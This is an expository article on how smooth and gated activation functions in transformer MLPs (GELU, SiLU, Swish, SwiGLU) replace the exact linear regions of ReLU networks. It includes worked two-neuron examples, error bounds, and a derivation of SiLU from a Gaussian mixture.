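# Smooth and gated activations in transformers and the loss of exact linear regions

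## Linear regions in ReLU networks and the activations that replaced ReLU

An artificial neural network alternates between linear steps, which add up the incoming numbers multiplied by learned weights, and an activation function, a fixed scalar function applied to each resulting number separately. Without the activation function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. For much of the 2010s, the usual activation function was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because ReLU is piecewise linear, a network built from it is too. Its input space divides into regions with flat sides, and inside each region the whole network equals one affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus an offset). These linear regions give an exact but enormous description of what the network computes, and some researchers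 have tried to build on it in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally.

Today's language models are transformers, and most use smooth activations instead of ReLU, usually combined with multiplicative gating, so they don't have exact linear regions. Whether linear regions still describe these models approximately, and with how much error, depends on the part of the model.

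### The parts of a transformer block

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. A stack of blocks then adds to these vectors, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream.

Each block makes two such additions. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a comparison of small bilingual language models, writes them in a form that many current models share:

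u = x + Mixer(N(x))

x′ = u + FFN(N(u))

Here x is the residual stream at one position. The mixer is usually attention, which moves information between positions by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier tokens. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers summing to one, and the scores depend on the text.

N is normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before each update. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries.

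A transformer's feed-forward network (FFN), also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. One matrix maps the position's vector to a larger set of hidden neurons, an activation function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original dimension. Attention and normalization are not piecewise linear whatever the activation function, so the analysis starts with the MLP alone.

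### Why a fixed pattern gives an affine map

A hidden neuron receives a number a = w·x + b, its pre-activation, and outputs φ(a), where φ is the activation function. For ReLU, φ(a) = max(0, a). One can also write this as a multiplied by a switch, which is 1 when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, used this to write a ReLU network with one hidden layer as

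f(x) = W_out D(x) (Wx + b) + b_out

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix holding the switches. All of the nonlinearity sits in D(x). The list of which neurons have positive and which have negative pre-activations is the on/off pattern, and as long as the pattern stays the same, D is a constant matrix. Multiplying out then gives

f(x) = (W_out D W) x + (W_out D b + b_out)

which is a matrix times x plus an offset, so an affine map. Neurons that are off simply drop out of the product.

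The inputs that share an activation pattern form a convex polytope, possibly an unbounded one. Neuron i is on when w_i·x + b_i > 0, which holds on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A full pattern imposes one such inequality per neuron, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form an intersection of half-spaces. This set is convex because, along the straight line between two inputs with the same pattern, every pre-activation moves linearly between two numbers of the same sign and therefore cannot change sign.

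The same argument applies to deeper layers. Inside one region of the first layer, the second layer's pre-activations are still affine functions of x, so each second-layer neuron cuts that region with a flat boundary. The boundary bends when it passes into the next first-layer region, because the affine function changes there. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the set of inputs sharing a pattern is convex at any depth. They also distinguished these sets from linear regions, which much of the literature treats as the same thing. Two neighbouring patterns can produce the same affine map, for instance when every neuron in some later layer is off and the earlier layers no longer affect the output. The two polytopes then merge into one linear region, which need not be convex. For generic weights, most patterns have their own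 affine map.

### A network with two neurons

A very small case shows all of this. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations

a1 = x1

a2 = x1 + x2 − 1

and let the output be y = φ(a1) − 2φ(a2). With φ = ReLU, the lines x1 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1 cut the plane into four regions:

| a1 | a2 | Inputs | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | −x1 − 2x2 + 2 |
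| on | off | x1 > 0, x1 + x2 < 1 | x1 |
| off | on | x1 < 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | −2x1 − 2x2 + 2 |
| off | off | x1 < 0, x1 + x2 < 1 | 0 |

At the input (2, 0.5), the pre-activations are 2 and 1.5. Both neurons are on, so y = 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. The local map in the first row also gives −2 − 1 + 2 = −1. The nearest boundary, the line x1 + x2 = 1, is 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06 away, so the local map stays exact for any change to the input shorter than that.

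The closest point on that line is (1.25, −0.25). The maps on its two sides, −x1 − 2x2 + 2 and x1, both give 1.25 there, so the output is continuous at that point. The gradient changes from (−1, −2) to (1, 0) across the line, and the difference is what the second neuron contributed on the first side.

### What the regions are good for

This geometry makes a ReLU network easier to explain. Each input has a discrete code, its on/off pattern, and all inputs with the same code share one affine map. The map matches the network exactly, so within a region one can read the network like a linear regression, with a fixed weight for each input feature. The network's weights determine the equations of the boundaries, so one can compute how far an input is from the nearest place where the explanation changes. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) built an interpretability method on this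 partition. It stresses that a network cannot produce every conceivable pattern. If the small example had a third neuron, there would be eight conceivable patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one pattern would match no input.

The problem is how many regions there can be. For one hidden layer of m neurons reading n inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to n, a formula Pascanu and colleagues took from the classical theory of hyperplane arrangements. Two neurons and two inputs give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. An MLP layer the size of those in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 3,072 neurons reading 768 inputs, and with ReLU its maximum would be a number with roughly 750 digits. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proved that the maximum also grows exponentially with the number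 of layers.

Real networks stay far below that maximum. Hanin and Rolnick bounded the average number of regions, over random weights, by roughly Nⁿ/n! for N neurons and n inputs, up to a constant and regardless of depth. They also trained small networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits and counted the regions on planes through the origin and two training images. The count began near N²/2, as they had predicted, and changed little during training. Regions on a plane are few enough to count, but in 768 dimensions there are still too many activation patterns to list, so any practical use of the regions has to group them.

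### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed a way to group linear regions. Interpretability researchers commonly treat a direction in the space of neuron activations as the unit of meaning, with the direction representing a feature and the length representing how strongly it is present. Black and colleagues saw two problems with this. Neurons, and some directions, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things (one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to dog noses and to metal poles). Directions also do not keep their meaning when scaled. Lengthening an activation vector without turning it pushes neurons in later layers across their thresholds, and the network may then compute something else. When they scaled up a hidden activation for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's prediction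 changed to cheetah.

Their alternative starts from the on/off pattern of neurons over some range of layers, which they call a spline code. Crossing one boundary flips one neuron, as in the two-neuron example, so polytopes with similar codes should have similar maps, provided no single neuron has unusually large weights. They treat a feature as a group of neighbouring polytopes that transform their inputs in much the same way. They tested three predictions of this view on two networks. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network with ReLU neurons, so its polytopes are exact. GPT-2 Small uses GELU, a smooth activation function.

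The first prediction was that a polysemantic direction would overlap with several regions, each with a single meaning. Of the three predictions, this is the only one they tested on both GPT-2 Small and InceptionV1. They clustered activations from both networks and found that most clusters had one recognizable theme, such as a type of animal in the image network or DNA strings in the language model. Then they reduced GPT-2 Small's activations to bits, above or below threshold, and clustered the bits. These clusters also made sense. One contained decimal points in numbers, and another contained spans of time. But they also used a standard factorization method to extract 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, and those directions were largely monosemantic too, whereas a strong form of the proposal would predict that their meanings change from polytope to polytope.

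Black and colleagues tested the second prediction, that boundaries are denser where meanings change, only on InceptionV1. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons whose on/off state differed between the two and divided the count by the distance between the activation vectors. Pairs from different classes had more boundaries per unit of distance than pairs from the same class. The effect is small but statistically very clear, it grows towards the output layer, and it does not appear in an untrained network.

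The evidence for the third prediction was weaker. If boundaries mark the range within which a direction keeps its meaning, scaling an activation vector should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense. In InceptionV1, the density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original vector, but the class often changed far from that peak, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues count this as partial support.

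The evidence that depends on the geometry comes from a ReLU network. GPT-2 Small's activation function is smooth at zero, so the bits record the signs of the pre-activations but don't identify a set of inputs that share one affine map. The clusters show that the signs carry a lot of information about the text, which is interesting but a weaker claim, and clustering the raw activations had worked as well. Black and colleagues listed smooth activations and attention among their unsolved problems, but held that the argument extends to GELU if an input can belong to several regions with different probabilities.

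### GELU, SiLU and Swish

The activation functions that displaced ReLU look much like it from a distance. All of them have the form φ(a) = a·g(a), where the factor g(a), the gate, runs from 0 for very negative a to 1 for very positive a:

| Name | φ(a) | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, a) | a step from 0 to 1 at a = 0 |
| GELU | a·Φ(a) | Φ(a), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a |
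| SiLU | a·σ(a) | σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the logistic sigmoid |
| Swish | a·σ(βa) | the sigmoid with adjustable steepness β |

In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) derived GELU from dropout, a training method that randomly sets neurons to zero. They made each neuron's chance of being kept depend on its own input and took the average result. GELU beat ReLU in all of their comparisons, mostly by small margins. The median error was 7.89% against 8.16% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 12.57% against 12.67% on part-of-speech tagging of tweets. GELU still became the activation function of the early transformer language models, including BERT and GPT (*Hadamax Encoding*, 2025).

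SiLU originated in reinforcement learning. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, derived it from the energy function of the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of network, and tested it on a hard variant of Tetris. Shallow networks averaged 214 points with SiLU and 191 with ReLU. Deeper networks scored 217 and 215, no real difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the same function and found that it performed worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU.

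Ramachandran, Zoph and Le found Swish through an automated search, described in *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017). Their program built candidate functions from simple operations, trained a small image classifier with each one, and kept the best. On ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark, replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in one network and 0.6 in another. Swish equals SiLU at β = 1 and the linear function a/2 at β = 0, and it approaches ReLU as β grows. Hendrycks and Gimpel's fast approximation to GELU is Swish with β = 1.702.

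When Ramachandran and colleagues let a network learn β, the values spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1. These values alone don't show how ReLU-like the network is, because doubling β has the same effect on the gate as doubling the weights that feed the neuron. How closely a neuron acts like a ReLU depends on the size of its pre-activations relative to the width of the curve.

Many papers write "Swish" when they mean SiLU. In *Three Decades of Activations*, a survey of 400 activation functions, Kunc and Kléma (2024) classify SiLU as fixed and Swish as trainable, but remark that the two are virtually identical.

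An MLP with GELU or SiLU activations has no exact linear regions unless it is affine on its whole input space. Both activations are analytic, and sums and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, so the MLP is too. The behaviour of an analytic function on any ball of inputs, however small, determines it everywhere. An MLP that was exactly affine on one such ball would therefore be affine on the whole space.

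### Gated layers

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) went beyond changing the activation curve and introduced the gated linear unit (GLU), which computes two linear functions of the input in parallel, passes one through a sigmoid, and multiplies the two entry by entry. The ungated half gives training signals a path that does not shrink them at every layer. On a benchmark of about a billion words, the paper's convolutional model reached a perplexity of 38.1 (lower is better), compared with 39.8 for a similar recurrent network.

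Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, applied the idea to the transformer's MLP and tried different functions on the gate. The layer computes W_out[φ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux)], where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, Gx is the gate branch and Ux is the value branch. It is called GLU when φ is the sigmoid σ, ReGLU when φ is ReLU, GEGLU when φ is GELU, and SwiGLU when φ is SiLU. Leaving φ out gives a bilinear layer. In model code, G, U and W_out usually appear as the gate, up and down projections. Because a gated layer has three matrices where the ordinary MLP has two, Shazeer cut the number of hidden neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count and the computation equal.

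He trained each version on T5's task of filling in missing stretches of text. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) later repeated the comparison in models of 223 million parameters. Lower is better in both columns:

| MLP layer | Log-perplexity, Shazeer | Final loss, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* |
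|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.865 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.863 |
| Swish (β = 1) | 1.683 | 1.865 |
| GLU | 1.663 | 1.834 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.832 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 1.807 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.806 |

Surprisingly, the first three rows show that replacing ReLU with a smooth curve and changing nothing else barely improved the results in either study. Adding a gate did help, even a ReLU gate. In Shazeer's runs, even a bilinear layer, which has no activation function, reached 1.648, beating every ungated layer. Smoothness seems to matter somewhat with a gate: GEGLU and SwiGLU are ahead of ReGLU by about 0.01 in Shazeer's runs and by about 0.025 in the later ones. Shazeer ran each full-length training once, and shorter repeats varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the gap between ReGLU and SwiGLU in those runs is hard to distinguish from noise. The gain from gating is several times larger than that gap.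 It also carried over to other tasks, though less evenly. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the average score rose from 72.76 with ReLU to 74.56 with SwiGLU.

If these numbers are a fair guide, model designers gave up piecewise linearity mainly to gain multiplicative gating, and the smoothness of the activation was incidental. Replacing the smooth gate with ReLU, as ReGLU does, would not restore the linear regions, because within each region ReGLU multiplies two linear functions of the same input and is therefore quadratic. Why gating helps is still unclear. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence", and six years later *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) described the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

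### What current models use

By 2024 SwiGLU was the most widely used GLU variant in large language models, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), and research from late 2026 still treats it as the default. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) replaces LayerNorm and GELU with RMSNorm and SwiGLU to make a small stand-in for Meta's Llama models. Its stand-in for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token to a few of many small MLPs), has 64 SwiGLU experts per layer. New designs use SwiGLU as the baseline. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that its layer, which is also gated, lowers perplexity relative to SwiGLU by between 0.30% and 1.65% across 11 model configurations.

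Among open-weight models, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) lists SwiGLU for the dense models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family and a GELU gate for Google's Gemma. The paper is a useful source for these details because its method for recovering an MLP's weights from its outputs relies on formulas specific to the activation function.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model with 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active for each token, instead uses squared ReLU in its mixture-of-experts layers (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The experiments in *Training nGPT* (2026) use the Nemotron 3 architecture, including squared ReLU, although the original nGPT used SwiGLU.

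Squared ReLU, φ(a) = max(0, a)², keeps ReLU's sharp on/off pattern but is not linear where a neuron is on. A neuron with a negative pre-activation still outputs exactly zero, so the boundaries of a single layer are still hyperplanes, but a neuron that is on contributes the square of its pre-activation. In the two-neuron example, the region containing (2, 0.5) keeps its shape, but the formula inside it becomes x1² − 2(x1 + x2 − 1)², which equals −0.5 at that point. A second layer's boundaries would then be curved, and its regions would no longer have to be convex. Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses squared ReLU, therefore has a discrete code for each MLP input but no affine map to go with it, while the MLPs of Qwen3 and Gemma have neither.

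## One GELU or SiLU neuron beside a ReLU neuron

GELU and SiLU rule out exact linear regions because both functions are analytic. The size of their deviation from ReLU is more useful to know because it can be computed for each neuron.

### Why no patch is exactly affine

A function is analytic if, around every point, it equals a power series, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the distance from that point, plus a multiple of the distance squared, and so on. ReLU is not analytic at zero. It equals zero everywhere to the left, so every coefficient would have to be zero, but its slope on the right is 1.

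GELU and SiLU are both analytic, as *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves. The exponential function has a power series everywhere, so it is analytic. SiLU, a/(1 + e^(−a)), is a quotient of analytic functions whose denominator is never zero, so it is analytic too. For GELU, integrating the power series of e^(−t²) term by term gives a series for the gate. Products of analytic functions are also analytic, so the result extends to MLPs with a gate branch. All 18 language models in the paper's survey use analytic activations, though the survey does not include Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses squared ReLU.

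Now suppose that a GELU network f equals some affine map L on a small ball of inputs.

1. The difference h = f − L is analytic and is zero throughout the ball, so all its derivatives are zero there as well.
2. Walk in a straight line from the ball to any other input. Let p be the furthest point such that h and all its derivatives are zero the whole way up to p.
3. The derivatives are continuous, so they are also zero at p itself.
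4. Every coefficient of the power series around p is therefore zero, which makes h zero in a small ball around p. That ball contains points further along the walk, so p can only be the end of the walk.

Since the end point was arbitrary, f equals L everywhere, so the network cannot equal an affine function in one region and a different function in another. Some networks are affine everywhere. For example, two GELU neurons with opposite weights give φ(a) − φ(−a) = a.

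In *The Zero Set of a Real Analytic Function*, Mityagin (2015) gives a short proof that an analytic function is zero only on a set without volume, such as a point, a curve or a surface, unless it is zero everywhere. A GELU network that is not affine therefore matches any given affine map only on such a set. The same argument applies to a whole transformer with softmax attention, GELU or SiLU, and a LayerNorm that adds a small positive constant to the variance, because *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) proves that such a transformer is analytic in its continuous inputs.

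The theorem concerns exact equality and does not bound the size of any difference. When a GELU neuron's pre-activation is above about 5.5, single-precision arithmetic rounds the gate to exactly 1.

### The distance from ReLU

Both gates are symmetric, in the sense that g(−a) = 1 − g(a). When a is positive, ReLU outputs a and the smooth neuron outputs a·g(a), so the smooth neuron falls short by a·g(−a). When a is negative, ReLU outputs zero and the smooth neuron goes below zero by the same amount. One formula covers both sides:

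ReLU(a) − φ(a) = |a|·g(−|a|)

At input a, GELU differs from ReLU by |a|Φ(−|a|), which is at most about 0.17, near |a| = 0.75. SiLU differs from ReLU by |a|σ(−|a|), which is at most about 0.28, near |a| = 1.28. For negative inputs, the difference is largest at the lowest point of the curve, which Elfwing and colleagues described as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights.

GELU approaches ReLU much faster than SiLU does as the pre-activation a grows in magnitude. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) shows that the gap between GELU and ReLU is never larger than the standard normal density at a, which is 0.0044 at a = 3 and 0.00013 at a = 4. SiLU's gap shrinks only about as fast as |a|e^(−|a|). A GELU neuron comes within 0.01 of ReLU when |a| reaches about 2.7, and a SiLU neuron does so at about 6.5.

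| a | ReLU | GELU | GELU slope | SiLU | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.000 | −0.001 | −0.072 | −0.053 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.142 | −0.088 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.085 | −0.238 | −0.091 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.083 | −0.269 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 1.083 | 0.731 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.085 | 1.762 | 1.091 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 1.012 | 2.858 | 1.088 |
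| 4 | 4 | 4.000 | 1.001 | 3.928 | 1.053 |

The slopes of GELU and SiLU range from slightly below ReLU's 0 to slightly above its 1. GELU's slope is Φ(a) + a·n(a), where n is the standard normal density. The derivative of this slope, n(a)(2 − a²), changes sign at ±√2, so the slope has its extremes there. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the maximum as 1.129, and by symmetry the minimum is −0.129. SiLU's extremes are about 1.10 and −0.10, near ±2.4.

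A GELU neuron with a clearly positive pre-activation amplifies small changes slightly more than a ReLU neuron does. When the pre-activation is moderately negative, increasing it lowers the output. For example, raising it from −2 to −1 lowers the output from −0.046 to −0.159.

### Two linear maps where ReLU has one

A ReLU neuron multiplies its pre-activation by 0 or 1 to get its output, and that same number is the slope of the output. In a smooth neuron, the multiplier and the slope are generally different, so either could be used to define the linear map at an input.

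The frozen map holds the gate at its current value and multiplies by g(a). The tangent map uses the true derivative,

φ′(a) = g(a) + a·g′(a)

The second term is zero for ReLU because its gate is constant on each side of zero. For GELU at a = 2, the frozen factor is 0.977 and the tangent slope is 1.085. At a = −1 they have opposite signs, with a frozen factor of 0.159 and a tangent slope of −0.083. Frozen factors stay between 0 and 1, and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) notes that they never fall as the pre-activation rises. Unlike tangent slopes, they can therefore be read as how far a neuron is on.

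In the two-neuron example, the output is y = φ(a1) − 2φ(a2), and the pre-activations at the input (2, 0.5) are 2 and 1.5. ReLU gives y = −1 there, GELU gives −0.845 and SiLU gives −0.691. The frozen and tangent maps both reproduce these outputs exactly, but with different coefficients. The last two columns compare each map's prediction with the true output after x2 rises from 0.5 to 0.8:

| Map at (2, 0.5) | x1 | x2 | Offset | Predicted y at (2, 0.8) | True y |
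|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −1 | −2 | 2 | −1.600 | −1.600 |
| GELU, frozen | −0.889 | −1.866 | 1.866 | −1.405 | −1.516 |
| GELU, tangent | −1.170 | −2.255 | 2.622 | −1.522 | −1.516 |
| SiLU, frozen | −0.754 | −1.635 | 1.635 | −1.182 | −1.328 |
| SiLU, tangent | −0.992 | −2.083 | 2.334 | −1.316 | −1.328 |

The tangent map predicts the effect of the change much better than the frozen map because it includes the movement of the gates. The frozen map is better for attribution because it splits the output the network actually produced into a contribution from each input, using only the weights and the current gates. The tangent map can also be written as a sum of contributions, but it needs an extra offset to correct for slopes that overshoot. In a ReLU network, one map serves both purposes, which is much of the appeal of linear regions.

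### A radius in place of a region

The ReLU map at (2, 0.5) is exact for any change shorter than 1.06, the distance to the nearest boundary. The tangent map of a GELU or SiLU neuron has no such boundary. Its error grows from zero roughly with the square of the change, so the range over which it is usable depends on the chosen error tolerance.

Taylor's theorem gives a guarantee. If the input changes by Δx, the pre-activation changes by w·Δx, and the error of the tangent map for one neuron is at most

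½ · max|φ″| · (w·Δx)²

For GELU, max|φ″| is about 0.80, at a = 0. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) also gives the most negative value of φ″, about −0.11. For SiLU, the maximum is 0.5, also at a = 0. With a tolerance of 0.01, the guarantee holds until the pre-activation has moved by 0.16 for GELU or 0.2 for SiLU. Dividing these distances by the length of w gives the radius in input space.

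This radius is often much smaller than necessary, because almost all of the curvature is near a = 0. When x2 rose by 0.3 in the example, the error bound for GELU was 0.072, but the actual error was 0.005. If a GELU neuron's pre-activation stays above 3 or below −3, its second derivative is at most 0.031 in magnitude, which reduces the error bound by a factor of about 25.

The ReLU boundary point closest to (2, 0.5) is (1.25, −0.25), where the second neuron's pre-activation has fallen from 1.5 to 0. The ReLU network's linear map from (2, 0.5) is still exact there, but the GELU network's tangent map predicts 1.723 when the actual output is 1.118. The GELU network's gradient changes gradually across the boundary, while ReLU's jumps between (−1, −2) and (1, 0). At the boundary point, the GELU gradient is about (0.12, −1), close to the midpoint of those two.

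Maximum curvature is a poor measure of how far a function is from ReLU. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) shows that the second derivative of Swish, a·σ(βa), peaks at β/2. As β grows, the largest gap to ReLU shrinks as 0.28/β, while the Taylor guarantee gets worse. ReLU itself has exact linear regions, but its second derivative has no finite maximum. The slope of Swish rises by 1 in total for any β. A larger β confines that rise to a narrower band, so fewer inputs fall inside it, but the tangent map loses accuracy faster for those that do.

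### Many neurons and many layers

An MLP layer sums the outputs of thousands of neurons, so their tangent errors add up too. In an invented example, a layer has 3,072 GELU neurons, as in GPT-2 Small, every pre-activation moves by 0.1, and every output weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Each neuron's tangent error is then at most 0.004. If all the weighted errors have the same sign, the total for one output coordinate can reach 1.2. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the typical total is at most about 0.02. Every GELU neuron curves upwards near a = 0, so any cancellation there must come from the signs of the output weights.

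Depth adds a second effect. For a chain of two scalar functions, f(x) = f2(f1(x)), the chain rule gives

f″ = f2″ · (f1′)² + f2′ · f1″

The first layer stretches a change before it reaches the second, and the second layer's error grows with the square of what it receives. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, extend this to whole networks. They define normalized curvature C as the size of the second derivative divided by the size of the gradient, so that simply scaling up a function does not make it count as more curved. The derivation in their appendix gives

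C_f(x) ≤ Σ_i n_i · C_i(x) · s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_(i−1)

where n_i is the width of layer i, C_i is its own normalized curvature, and s_j is the most that layer j can stretch a small change. If every layer stretches by 1.5, the product for the twelfth layer is already 86.

For a GELU transformer, this bound is a guide to how errors grow but doesn't give a usable number. Srinivas and colleagues leave out self-attention and work out the activation step for softplus, a smooth function whose slope is always positive. GELU's slope passes through zero near a = −0.75, where dividing by it makes the normalized curvature infinite. The chain rule still holds without the division. The width factor alone would also make the bound enormous for a layer of 3,072 neurons, and the cancellation between neurons suggests that the true value is usually much smaller.

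They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 photographs with a very sharp softplus that imitates ReLU. The loss had an average normalized curvature, C, of 271. Penalizing the curvature and the gradient during training lowered C to 25, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. For a step of length r along the gradient, the quadratic part of the change in loss is roughly ½·C·r times the linear part, so the step length at which it reaches a tenth of the linear part rose from about 0.0007 to 0.008. Training, as well as architecture, therefore affects how far a linear approximation stays accurate.

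### The size of the pre-activations

Every gap and curvature above is a function of a, so the verdict on a real network depends on which values of a occur in it. A calculation in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives a reference point. If pre-activations follow a standard normal distribution, the root-mean-square gap between GELU and ReLU is 0.127. ReLU's own root-mean-square output is then 0.707, so the gap is 18% of it. Repeating the calculation for other spreads, still with a mean of zero, gives very different answers:

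| Standard deviation of a | GELU gap, relative to ReLU output | SiLU gap, relative to ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 60% |
| 1 | 18% | 30% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% |

In the first row, GELU is much closer to the straight line a/2 than to ReLU, differing from the line by only 19% on the same scale. In the last row, most neurons are clearly on or clearly off, and the on/off pattern describes the layer well. The formula is the same in both rows. Which row is realistic depends on the weights learned in training, so it can only be determined by measuring trained models.

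## Smooth activations as probabilities over regions

The gate of a GELU or SiLU neuron is a number between 0 and 1, so it looks like the probability that the neuron is on. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, use this idea to derive SiLU from ReLU. They write a ReLU neuron as a hard choice between two affine functions, then replace the choice with probabilities. Black and colleagues' proposal for extending the polytope lens to smooth activations relies on the same derivation. The derivation is exact for SiLU, but it is less clear what events the probabilities describe.

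### A ReLU neuron as a choice between two clusters

A ReLU neuron outputs the larger of two affine functions of its input:

ReLU(w·x + b) = max(0, w·x + b)

One function is the constant 0 and the other is the pre-activation a. Choosing between them means deciding which side of the neuron's hyperplane the input is on, and one can also make that decision by measuring distances. Put one cluster centre at the origin and another at w, treating the weight vector as a point in input space. An input is closer to w than to the origin when

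w·x − ½‖w‖² > 0

If the bias equals −½‖w‖², this is the condition for the neuron to be on. The neuron then assigns each input to the nearer centre, as the K-means clustering algorithm does. The second neuron of the running example meets this requirement, with weights (1, 1) and bias −1. Its centres are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the boundary x1 + x2 = 1 runs halfway between them.

Most neurons have some other bias, which moves the boundary closer to one of the centres. Balestriero and Baraniuk handle this with a Gaussian mixture, a model in which each input comes from one of several clusters. Here, the input comes from the "off" cluster around the origin or the "on" cluster around w, with standard normal noise added to every coordinate. Let the odds of "on" before seeing the input be exp(b + ½‖w‖²) to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing x are

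exp(b + ½‖w‖²) · exp(w·x − ½‖w‖²) = exp(w·x + b) = e^a

The squared lengths cancel, and the pre-activation a is the log odds that the input came from the "on" cluster. That cluster is therefore the more probable one exactly when a is positive, so applying the more probable cluster's affine function gives ReLU, whatever the bias.

At the input (2, 0.5), the squared distance to the second neuron's "on" centre is 1.25, and the squared distance to its "off" centre is 4.25. Half the difference is 1.5, which is the neuron's pre-activation. The first neuron has weights (1, 0) and bias 0. Its centres are at the same distances, but its prior log odds are 0.5, so its pre-activation is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

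Those prior log odds correspond to a probability of 0.62 for "on" and 0.38 for "off". Balestriero and Baraniuk find the same two probabilities for a neuron with zero bias and a common weight initialization. They assign the larger one to the off state, which seems to be a mistake, since their formula gives it to the on state.

### From the hard choice to SiLU

ReLU's choice between on and off discards information about confidence. A neuron with a = 0.01 and one with a = 10 are both on, although the first neuron's input is almost on the boundary. Balestriero and Baraniuk list two more drawbacks. A neuron that is off for every input stops learning, because training signals reach only the selected function. The gradient also jumps at the boundary.

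Their remedy is to keep both affine functions and weight each by its probability. Odds of e^a correspond to a probability of σ(a), so the output becomes

σ(a)·a + (1 − σ(a))·0 = a·σ(a)

which is SiLU. The weights and the bias are the same as before, and only the rule for combining the two functions has changed. The same change turns max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers, into a softmax-weighted average, much as attention averages over positions instead of picking one.

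ReLU and SiLU are two settings of a more general rule. Let t be the weight on the "on" function, and choose t to maximize

β·t·a + (1 − β)·H(t), where H(t) = −t log t − (1 − t) log(1 − t)

The first term is largest when all the weight is on the larger function. H is the entropy, which is largest when the weight is split evenly. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

log(t/(1 − t)) = a·β/(1 − β), so t = σ(s·a) with s = β/(1 − β)

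The output t·a is then a·σ(s·a), which is Swish with steepness s. (Papers on Swish usually call the steepness β, but in Balestriero and Baraniuk's notation β is the weight in the objective.) The last column of the table gives the output of the two-neuron example at (2, 0.5).

| β | Steepness s | Activation | Gates at a = 2 and a = 1.5 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a/2, a linear neuron | 0.500, 0.500 | −0.500 |
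| 0.25 | 0.33 | Swish | 0.661, 0.622 | −0.546 |
| 0.5 | 1 | SiLU | 0.881, 0.818 | −0.691 |
| 0.63 | 1.70 | Swish, close to GELU | 0.968, 0.928 | −0.848 |
| 0.8 | 4 | Swish | 1.000, 0.998 | −0.993 |
| 1 | no limit | ReLU | 1, 1 | −1.000 |

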